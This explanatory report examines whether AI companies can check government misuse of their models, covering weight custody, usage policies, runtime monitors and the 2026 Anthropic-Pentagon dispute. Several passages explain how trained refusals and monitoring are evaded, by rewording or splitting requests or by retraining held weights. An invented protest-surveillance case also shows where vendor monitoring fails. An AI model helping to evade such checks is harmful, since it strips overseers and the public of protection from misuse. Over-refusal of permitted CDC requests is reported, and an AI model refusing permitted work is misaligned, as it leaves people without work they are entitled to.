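# AI companies as a check on government misuse: control of model weights and usage policies

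## What a company controls when a government uses its model

The United States government buys its most capable artificial intelligence from private companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies set terms for how customers may use their models, and some of the terms cover uses a government might want, such as watching its own population or letting a weapon pick its own target. A company that can refuse such uses seems like a check on the state, and many people welcome that. Others argue that a supplier should not set limits for an elected government, and that voters, legislators and judges already have that job.

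In early 2026, a dispute became public over Anthropic's refusal to let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War) use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and this barred it from covered contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see into, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. A vendor's control over a deployed model depends mostly on whose computers it runs on and who can access them.

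### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and software that does arithmetic with them. A company trains the model by feeding it enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output is good. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are used at each step (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*).

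Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. The software turns a user's request into numbers, passes them through the weights and turns the result back into text. Training a leading model takes millions of processor-hours over weeks or months. Grogan points out that a company does this once per generation of model, while inference happens billions of times over the model's life.

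A model's weights are a file that people can copy. Anyone with a usable copy and enough computers can run the model without knowing how to train one or asking the company that trained it. The copy does not wear out, and running it does not require the user to report back to the company.

Ownership, licensing and custody usually go together in ordinary property, but they can be separated for model weights. A company may own the weights, and it may license them, which means giving someone permission to use them on conditions. Whoever has custody has physical and technical control of a particular copy. A film studio is in a similar position when a cinema has the reel, because the studio can sue over an unauthorised screening but cannot physically stop it.

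A developer can own a model without having custody of the copy that customers use. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS staff own and operate and that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts and answers. The developer's licence still applies, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* directs customers to the developers' own licence agreements and terms.

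### Four places a government's model can run

In the simplest arrangement, the model runs on the company's own servers. The agency sends requests and receives answers over the internet, and no copy of the weights leaves those servers. Whatever the company has promised about privacy, every request passes through equipment it controls.

A model can also run on a commercial cloud company's servers, as with Amazon's Bedrock. Some of these companies run separate data centres for public bodies, with different rules. Microsoft's *Azure Government* describes one such service, which offers OpenAI's models to US agencies. As of July 2025, Microsoft had not switched on all of its abuse monitoring there, and it made the customer responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect use that broke the terms. Automatic content filters stayed on by default, though an agency could apply to have them changed.

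A classified cloud is a set of data centres approved for secret government work and not connected to the public internet. Commercial cloud companies often run these too. The vendor delivers a version of its model for others to install, and people without a security clearance have no access. How much control the vendor keeps depends on its contract. Anthropic described in court how much it had. OpenAI claims much more control in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It says its model runs only in the cloud, alongside safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and that OpenAI employees with clearances work with the users. OpenAI published this account of its own contract the day after the deal, quoting a few clauses, and outsiders have little means of checking how the arrangement works in practice.

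Last, a government can hold the weights itself, either because a vendor handed them over or because a developer published them for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Grogan argues that the government then no longer depends on the vendor's policies or on the vendor staying in business, since no company can take the weights back. That seems right, but the copy will fall behind newer models, and it comes with whatever behavior the developer trained into it.

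Engineers have proposed ways for a company to hand over a copy of its model without giving up control of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that nobody can run the model outside an approved environment without a key. In that proposal, an oversight body grants the key. A vendor could in principle keep a key for itself, but a defence ministry seems very unlikely to accept a system that stops working when the supplier withholds the key.

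### The vendor's five levers

The usage policy, a set of written terms, is the control that gets the most attention. It works best before an agency has built anything with the model. AWS advises public-sector customers to read the developer's policy first and to look in particular for limits on surveillance, facial recognition, predictive policing and profiling. AWS adds that some of these limits are absolute, while the developer may grant exceptions to others. An agency that dislikes the terms will choose another supplier, so the policy has a real but modest effect. If an agency accepts the terms and then ignores them, the policy does nothing until someone finds out.

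A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and these refusals work even if no one detects the misuse. Because the training changes the weights themselves, the model keeps refusing wherever it is deployed, including on a network the developer will never see. But trained refusals can also block legitimate requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a 2025 case in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Those prompts would presumably have looked dangerous coming from anyone else. Anthropic had to resolve the problem with its cloud partners and the government.

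Governments worry most about refusals trained into the model. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a supply chain risk designation of Anthropic. The majority noted that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would be designed to refuse work the contract allowed. But refusals are a poor way for a company to enforce its policies, because it has to set them in advance without knowing the particular case. Users can often get around them by rewording the request, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model further until the refusals weaken.

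Runtime safeguards are separate programs that monitor requests and answers while the model runs. Some can block a request, while others only keep a record. Their value depends on who reviews what they flag. AWS's *Data retention* shows that a developer can require human review without seeing the material itself. To use two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a Bedrock customer must agree to let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and AWS employees may read them. Without that consent, the service returns an error. None of the material goes to Anthropic, the models' developer. Anthropic decides which customers may be exempt from retention, so it has some control over whether a record exists, but not over how anyone interprets it. No retention applies to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

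Microsoft has a comparable system. Its *Abuse monitoring* says that authorised employees may check prompts that the company's software has flagged. Microsoft exempts customers it has approved for "modified" monitoring from this human review.

Updates and renewals give a vendor influence over time. To change a model's behaviour permanently, a developer trains a new version and replaces the old one. It can do this overnight on its own servers, but in a classified cloud the cloud company and the Pentagon test the new version first, and the old one keeps running in the meantime. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) considers the issue from the government's side, offering an argument and a design but no experiments. It counts updates among the ways a supplier can shape military decisions from outside the chain of command. It proposes a right to stay on a tested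 version ("pinning"), a right to return to an earlier one, and systems in which one company's model can replace another's. These measures don't oblige a vendor to supply its next model. Because models improve quickly, the prospect of being left with last year's version can give the vendor some leverage in a negotiation.

Cutting off access is the bluntest control a company has. It can close an account on its own servers in minutes, but if someone else holds the weights, it has to ask them to end access. Even the threat may matter, since Wei and Shu note that the possibility of withdrawal shifts bargaining power once an institution has built its routines around one family of models. Scientific American, reporting on Claude's use at the Pentagon, said the hardest part of removing a model comes afterward, when people have to rework everything around it. That difficulty gives the vendor leverage,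 but it also gives the customer a good reason never to depend on a single vendor again. Withdrawal also ends the harmless uses along with the objectionable one, which makes it an awkward response to a single bad request.

The table compares the company's levers across the four arrangements. The entries for the classified cloud describe the usual position, but a contract can give the company more or less control.

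| Lever | Vendor's own servers | Commercial cloud | Classified cloud | Weights handed over or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Works: the vendor can look for breaches itself | Needs the cloud company to notice breaches and act on them | Needs the government to disclose its own breaches, unless the vendor has cleared staff inside | Needs a court to enforce the licence, once a breach comes to light |
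| Trained refusals | Work, and the vendor can revise them | Work, in the version delivered | Work, in the version delivered | Work until the holder retrains the model |
| Runtime safeguards | Work | Need the cloud company to run them and review what they flag | Need the government's consent | Gone, unless the holder chooses to run them |
| Updates and renewals | Work at once | The vendor can withhold a new version; replacing the old one needs the cloud company | The vendor can withhold a new version; replacing the old one needs the cloud company and the government | Gone for the existing copy; the vendor can only withhold later models |
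| Cutting off access | Works at once | Needs the cloud company | Needs the cloud company and the government | Gone |

A developer loses the most visibility into how its model is used when the model runs on Amazon Bedrock, where the developer can't see what customers ask. Moving from there to a classified cloud mainly changes whose help the developer needs to detect misuse. On Bedrock it needs help from Amazon, which has its own rules against abuse, while on a classified cloud it needs help from the government whose conduct is in question.

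### What counts as misuse

How much a company's control matters also depends on the type of misuse. Some misuse is plainly illegal regardless of the vendor's terms, such as when an official uses a model to track a former spouse or forge evidence. Few people would object to a company refusing to help with such acts, but they are hard for the company to detect.

Vendors also object to some lawful uses. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. One example is the use of personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers. A few scattered records reveal little about a person, but a model can assemble millions of them into a picture of someone's life. If no statute forbids this, the vendor's terms may be the only barrier, and an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the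 law permits, removes it. The complaint that vendors' restrictions are undemocratic is also strongest here, because a legislature could have banned the practice and has not.

The legality of some acts is disputed or secret. An agency's lawyers may have concluded in a classified memorandum that a programme is legal, and a court may disagree years later or never hear the case. In such cases, a clause allowing all lawful uses settles less than it appears to, because its effect depends on who decides what is lawful, and the vendor usually knows neither the facts nor the legal reasoning. More specific wording helps somewhat. In March 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a passage to their contract that rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including with purchased data. But an agency that collected data on Americans while pursuing foreigners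 could still argue that it had not deliberately tracked any Americans.

### An invented case: files on protest organisers

Suppose a federal agency has the names of forty people who organised marches against one of its policies. An analyst gives a model their social media posts, their permit applications and phone location records bought from a broker, and asks for a file on each person's home, employer, close associates and likely whereabouts next weekend. If the aim is to punish people for protesting, this violates the constitutional protection of speech and assembly, but part of the work may be routine if the police suspect two of the forty of arson. The agency's lawyers call all of it a threat assessment. With the model, one analyst can do in an afternoon what would otherwise have taken a roomful of people, any of whom might have refused or talked to a reporter.

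When a government uses a model on the vendor's own servers, the vendor has a fair chance of learning that the government is misusing it. The model may refuse a request, and the safeguards may flag it for staff to read if the contract allows that. An analyst who expects this can split the job into routine requests, such as a summary of some posts and a table of addresses, so that no single request looks like part of a file on a dissident. The vendor could still spot the pattern, because all the requests pass through its machines, but only if it keeps records and reviews them. Once it knows, it can demand an explanation or close the account the same day.

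If the agency uses the same model through Amazon's cloud, the developer learns nothing directly, though Amazon might detect the misuse. According to AWS's *Abuse detection*, when its automated systems identify a possible violation, Amazon may ask the customer whether it is complying with AWS's terms or the developer's policy, and may suspend a customer who does not answer or will not comply. The inquiry goes to the email address on the account, which is the agency's own. AWS's AI policy also forbids "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification", but the agency can reply that its lawyers consider the tracking lawful. That reply would not answer a developer's policy that bans this kind of surveillance outright, but Amazon would have to be willing to cut off a federal customer for breaking another company's rules. On Microsoft's government cloud, the agency has much of the duty to detect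 misuse, so the office compiling the files would have to monitor itself.

In a classified cloud, fewer people would know about the request: the analyst, a few superiors, and perhaps a cleared administrator. A vendor in Anthropic's position would not find out, but one in the position OpenAI describes might, if its safety software flagged the request and a cleared employee saw the alert. That employee could object to the agency, or go to an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances, but could not lawfully give the classified details to the press. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But the two sides would be arguing about whether compiling these files broke the terms, and the government would have most of the facts. The model may still refuse the request, but the analyst can then reword it and try again.

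If the agency runs the weights on its own machines, the vendor will probably learn of the analyst's files from the press, if at all. The model's trained refusals may slow the analyst until the agency's engineers retrain it. The vendor could later sue for breach of licence or decline to sell the agency its next model, but neither step would delete the files. The analyst's superiors, an inspector general, a judge or the legislature could stop the work, but one of them would first have to learn of it.

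## Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses

Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude or switch the model off, so its dispute with the Pentagon was about the wording of a contract. That wording caused little trouble for most of 2025. Pentagon staff had been using Claude Gov, the versions of Claude made for national security users, through other companies' platforms since March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for this work was looser than the one for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

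The Pentagon knew about both prohibitions and continued to buy from Anthropic. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By September 2025, however, Anthropic's policy had led to a conflict with the Trump administration over surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. These civilian agencies deal mostly with people inside the United States, so a limit on domestic surveillance affects their daily work much more than the military's.

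In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two old prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include the same clause, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his order.

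### The reasons for the two restrictions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, and later in public. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He supported the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk, and that the means of supervising such weapons do not exist yet. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

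This objection would no longer apply if the models became good enough. It also draws on a developer's knowledge of how its own product fails. But the Pentagon tests the weapons it buys, and could reasonably claim to be the better judge of what counts as reliable in combat. A manufacturer with this concern would normally issue a warning or disclaim liability and leave the decision to the customer, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use.

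The objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But his main argument was that the law had not caught up with what a model can do with personal data that the government can buy without a warrant. Anthropic did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it said that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights, an objection that a more reliable model would not resolve.

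In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, and that he was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. That is a fair description of the weapons restriction, but the surveillance restriction is harder to defend on those grounds, because there the company was judging what the law ought to forbid.

### From private emails to an ultimatum

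One early exchange seems to have done lasting damage. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December 2025 Michael was outraged by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States. Michael later told the California court that at a meeting on 4 December, probably the same conversation, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines.

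The court treated this as an offer to grant exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in operational decisions. Michael treated it as a demand for an approval role in the chain of command. Both readings are understandable. An offer to waive a rule on request is a concession in a commercial contract, but it also means that an officer with minutes to act has to phone a supplier first.

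Emails that became public in the litigation on 30 June 2026 show how little Michael and Amodei changed their positions in January and February. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several of them. After weeks of silence, Michael wrote in January that he hoped to engage with Amodei's "revised POV", and Amodei repeated the same two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered Anthropic one more chance to agree on principles. He also rejected Amodei's attempt to distinguish defensive from offensive weapons, saying the military recognised no such distinction. He had a point, since an interceptor that protects an airfield also protects the bombers taking off from it.

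The tone stayed polite. On 15 February Amodei thanked Michael and suggested that some of Anthropic's intent had been lost in the exchange of legal language (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*). He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

Amodei published an essay in January that called for hard limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the same theme in a New York Times interview in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". By mid-February the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic, a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), and was pressing four leading AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes.

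That month the press also reported that the military had used Claude in the US intervention in Venezuela. Whether Anthropic had objected to a military operation became a separate dispute. Michael told the California court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software contractor. The court did not identify the operation, and it could not tell from the evidence whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the work, its legality or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use.

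The federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled on a parallel designation in September, took the episode more seriously. Its judges relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break Claude's terms, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The courts did not agree on whether Anthropic had asked a passing question or claimed a breach, a difference that matters to a military customer.

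Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and the other federal agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

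Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. In his statement, he conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also promised to keep Claude available on the proposed terms for as long as a handover to another supplier required. The Next Web reported that he privately told Michael the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

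### The orders of 27 February and the talks that continued

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would get six months to phase it out. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

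A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a company selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer customer emails. He also said that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, which was inconsistent with calling it a danger to national security.

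Anthropic replied the same day that the law did not give him that authority. It argued that a designation could stop contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work but could not restrict their other business. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the wider ban. Before that concession, the federal personnel office had immediately blocked Claude, State Department officials had passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury had announced on Monday that it was ending all use.

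The negotiation continued anyway. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March, in a letter dated 3 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, thanked him for being fast and wrote "I think we are very close here". On 2 March he had signed the memorandum justifying the designation, which described Anthropic as hostile and the risk as unacceptable.

On 5 March he announced on X that there was no active negotiation. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, by contrast, described productive conversations over the previous several days about serving the Pentagon within the two exceptions, and about a smooth handover if that proved impossible. Many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been very close to a deal, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026).

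If Michael, a Pentagon negotiator, meant what he wrote on 4 March, the two sides were closer than their public statements suggested, and there was some wording he thought he could accept. He may also have been using the designation to pressure Anthropic into settling on his terms. He ended his email by saying he hoped the new draft would work because he was running out of time.

### The Pentagon's case

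Hegseth's main charge was that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The charge reflects a serious argument about who should decide. Voters choose the president, Congress passes laws, courts interpret them, and officers work within those laws. An unelected company that adds its own limits narrows what an elected government may do. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael believed the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say.

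The argument gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows. The Pentagon buys from several AI companies and reaches some of their models only through other contractors' products. If each company wrote its own exceptions, an officer would have to know which model each tool used and what its developer had forbidden. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also imprecise, so someone has to decide whether they cover a particular job. The Pentagon's own lawyers decide under an all-lawful-uses clause, whereas Anthropic's terms would at least have given the company grounds to dispute their decision.

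The Pentagon also played down the need for the restrictions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. He wrote that it wanted only permission to use Anthropic's AI for all lawful purposes, and that it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. On this view, Anthropic was putting military operations at risk to prevent uses that nobody intended.

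If the Pentagon had no plans for autonomous weapons, a ban on them would not have affected its plans, and Anthropic said that its two exceptions had not affected a single mission as far as it knew. The dispute was about future uses. Security Management pointed out that Congress had passed no law on military uses of AI and that the limits on autonomous weapons were the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon could rewrite. Anthropic wanted a promise in the contract, and the Pentagon resisted one, because it would have outlasted a change of policy, at least until the contract ended. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Security Management quotes, thought Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had written rules on both subjects.

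Michael also worried about the model itself. He said on a podcast that he did not want the arms maker Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons, because Anthropic's policy preferences might have influenced the model's answers. Semafor reported him saying that Boeing could use Claude for commercial jets but not for fighters. This is a coherent reason to buy from another company, but it does not explain the ultimatum, because signing would not have changed how Claude had been trained.

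Michael also had a personal interest in the negotiations. His financial disclosures showed that he had held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor, according to Guardian and ProPublica reporting cited by The Next Web. That is a reason to examine his conduct closely, but it doesn't affect whether a supplier should be able to limit a lawful use.

Amodei agreed with the Pentagon that it was the department's prerogative to choose contractors who shared its vision. The Pentagon had a strong case for taking its own business elsewhere, but it needs much more support to justify telling every other agency and every military contractor to do the same. Two courts later disagreed about how much of that the law allowed.

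### What each side stood to lose

The agreement itself gave the Pentagon little financial leverage over Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue projected over a full year), which the company put at $14 billion on 12 February 2026. Amodei says the company had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. A company that depended on the military for half its income could not have accepted the loss so easily.

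The wider ban threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than losing the agreement did. Anthropic told the court that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times the most the agreement could bring in over a year. So the government's leverage came almost entirely from its power over Anthropic's other customers.

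Anthropic's executives gave these estimates in a lawsuit where a large figure helped their side, though the government offered no evidence against the estimates. There were early signs of damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts about staying associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.

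On 26 March the California court suspended the measures before it, and the predicted losses did not show up in Anthropic's total revenue. The company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, a source told Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). The Pentagon agreement would be about 0.15% of that. Anthropic may have gained some customers from the dispute. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reported figures from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision.

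Government lawyers cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the designation had done no harm. The court gave this little weight because the growth they cited came after it had suspended the ban. That seems right. Nobody knows how much a fully enforced ban would have cost Anthropic, and a supplier deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon has to consider that cost as well as what Anthropic actually lost.

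The Pentagon also had something to lose. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military used Claude extensively in the war with Iran. Axios reported that some officials privately credited Anthropic with much of what they believed was a six-to-twelve-month lead over China in military AI. Security Management estimated that removing Claude would take at least three months. Staff would have to rearrange the data they fed to the models, rework how they shared information with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacements behaved as expected.

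Because of this dependence, Hegseth allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, but he did not accept Anthropic's restrictions to keep it. Amodei had also promised to continue service through a transition, giving up any leverage he might have had from threatening to leave abruptly. The promise was responsible in wartime, and he had little choice, because he had no way of shutting Claude down and the president was threatening prosecution. By early October 2026 the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including inside Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by the software company Palantir.

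Anthropic's next model gave it a stronger position than the old contract had. On 7 April, less than five weeks after the designation, the company announced that it would offer its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the model. News reports in the court record said that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was removing Anthropic's older model from the rest of the department.

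The Pentagon was still interested in Mythos in October, when 17 former national security officials cited that interest in a court filing as a sign of the harm that excluding Anthropic could do. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their brief, which asked the Washington appeals court to reconsider its ruling for the Pentagon. Despite the interest in the model, government lawyers were still defending the designation in November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

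## Claude inside classified networks: what Anthropic could not see or stop

The Pentagon defended its designation of Anthropic partly by arguing that the company could interfere with Claude during a war. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a court filing in which government lawyers wrote that the military "is not required to tolerate the risk that critical military systems will be jeopardized". They said Anthropic might switch Claude off or send a harmful update if it disapproved of an operation. Much of what the public knows about how the Pentagon ran Claude comes from Anthropic's efforts to show that it could not do either.

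Anthropic's main witness was Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Before joining the company in 2025, he spent six years at AWS, where he oversaw AI deployments for government clients, some in classified environments, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. He had an obvious interest in presenting his employer as harmless. But the Pentagon and its contractors, who run the systems he described, were in a good position to contradict him, and the government gave the California court no evidence that he was wrong.

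### How Claude reached the Pentagon's networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic did not install Claude Gov when the Pentagon started using it in 2025. According to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Some contractors built Claude into their own products, and others used it to make products they sold to the government. An analyst working in Palantir's Maven Smart System could rely on Claude without dealing with Anthropic.

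Most of the known uses were desk work, though mistakes in some of it, such as battle plans, can kill people. Amodei mentioned intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, and said that Anthropic was the first company to build custom models for national security customers. WIRED reported that Pentagon staff used Claude to analyse data, write memos and help generate battle plans.

In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. Classified work required clearances for both employees and company facilities, and some of Anthropic's staff obtained theirs.

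Ramasamy said that Claude ran in a government-secured, "air-gapped" system, meaning one with no connection to outside networks, and that a third-party contractor managed the system. A shutdown command from Anthropic could not have reached the model, and the system could not have sent Anthropic a record of what users were asking.

### Who held the weights

The California ruling does not identify who held the weights of Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington, describes the set-up but does not identify the holder either. An air-gapped system can't send questions to Anthropic's servers, so there must have been a working copy of the model on machines inside the network. Anthropic did not control those machines. That leaves a cloud company, a defence contractor, the Pentagon or some combination of them as the possible holders, and the holder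 may differ from one platform to another.

If Anthropic had ever tried to withdraw, its options would have depended on who held the copy of Claude. If a cloud company held it, Anthropic could have asked that company to remove it, perhaps with a contract to back up the request. The company would then have had to choose between a supplier and the US military, and few companies would probably choose the supplier during a war. If the Pentagon held the copy, Anthropic could only have asked the Pentagon to remove it or gone to court.

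Being allowed to run a model does not mean being able to copy it. An analyst who queries a model on a classified network has no more access to its weights than a member of the public has to the weights behind ChatGPT. The administrators of the machines may be able to reach the weights file and copy or retrain the model, depending on how the vendor and the cloud company have protected it. A licence can prohibit copying and retraining even where they are technically possible.

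The evidence in court was about what Anthropic could no longer do, and it did not establish that the Pentagon could copy or retrain Claude. The Pentagon's lawyers were worried about what Anthropic might train into future versions. This hints that the Pentagon could not retrain Claude or did not want to, since a customer that could freely retrain the models it received would have less reason to worry. But this is only an inference, because retraining a leading model is difficult and a military might prefer not to depend on doing it well.

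### How the Pentagon accepted a new version

Ramasamy called deployed Claude models static, because they do not learn from what users type and cannot "degrade or change on [their] own". Changing a model therefore meant replacing it completely, and the Pentagon had to agree to install the replacement.

Before agreeing to the new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested its security and evaluated its behaviour. Testers gave it prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, but it answered questions and responded to requests from the Pentagon. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could influence how its models worked for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

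This arrangement protects the military from unwanted changes, but it also delays welcome ones. If Anthropic discovered that the installed version often misread one format of map coordinates, it could only warn the Pentagon, offer a replacement and wait for the tests. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are unreliable, which is also a good reason for Anthropic to want to be able to correct them quickly. Anthropic had given up that ability, along with any means of interfering.

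### What Anthropic could do about misuse

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the usage policy for Claude Gov to be "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means or check directly. Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from someone else, and might then have had to complain through one of the companies that ran the platforms, because they had agreed to the policy.

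Anthropic seems to have learned about military uses partly through ordinary business conversations. The executive who questioned Claude's use in an operation was talking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. Without access to logs, a vendor depends heavily on contacts like this. Michael then cited the question as one reason for treating Anthropic as a security risk, which would probably discourage other vendors from asking.

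The commercial version of Claude comes with software that checks for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov had a much weaker monitor, which only recorded a risk score for each prompt, estimating how likely the request was to be harmful. The monitor could not block requests or change answers, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic also said it could not operate or access any other monitoring on the Pentagon's systems, including classifiers, which sort requests by type, and probes, which check the model's internal activity for warning signs.

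The scores could still help an investigator, but only one inside the government. If an analyst spent a week compiling files on protest organisers, the prompts might produce a series of high scores, and an inspector general with access to the records could start there. That depends on how long the Pentagon or its contractor keeps the scores and whether anyone checks them. Anthropic would be relying on that investigator to discover that its terms had been broken.

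Ramasamy wrote that Anthropic "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a running model. Anthropic also said that it had offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. It gave up little by offering this, since it had no way of exercising a veto, but the language would have addressed the Pentagon's stated fear more directly than an argument about access to servers.

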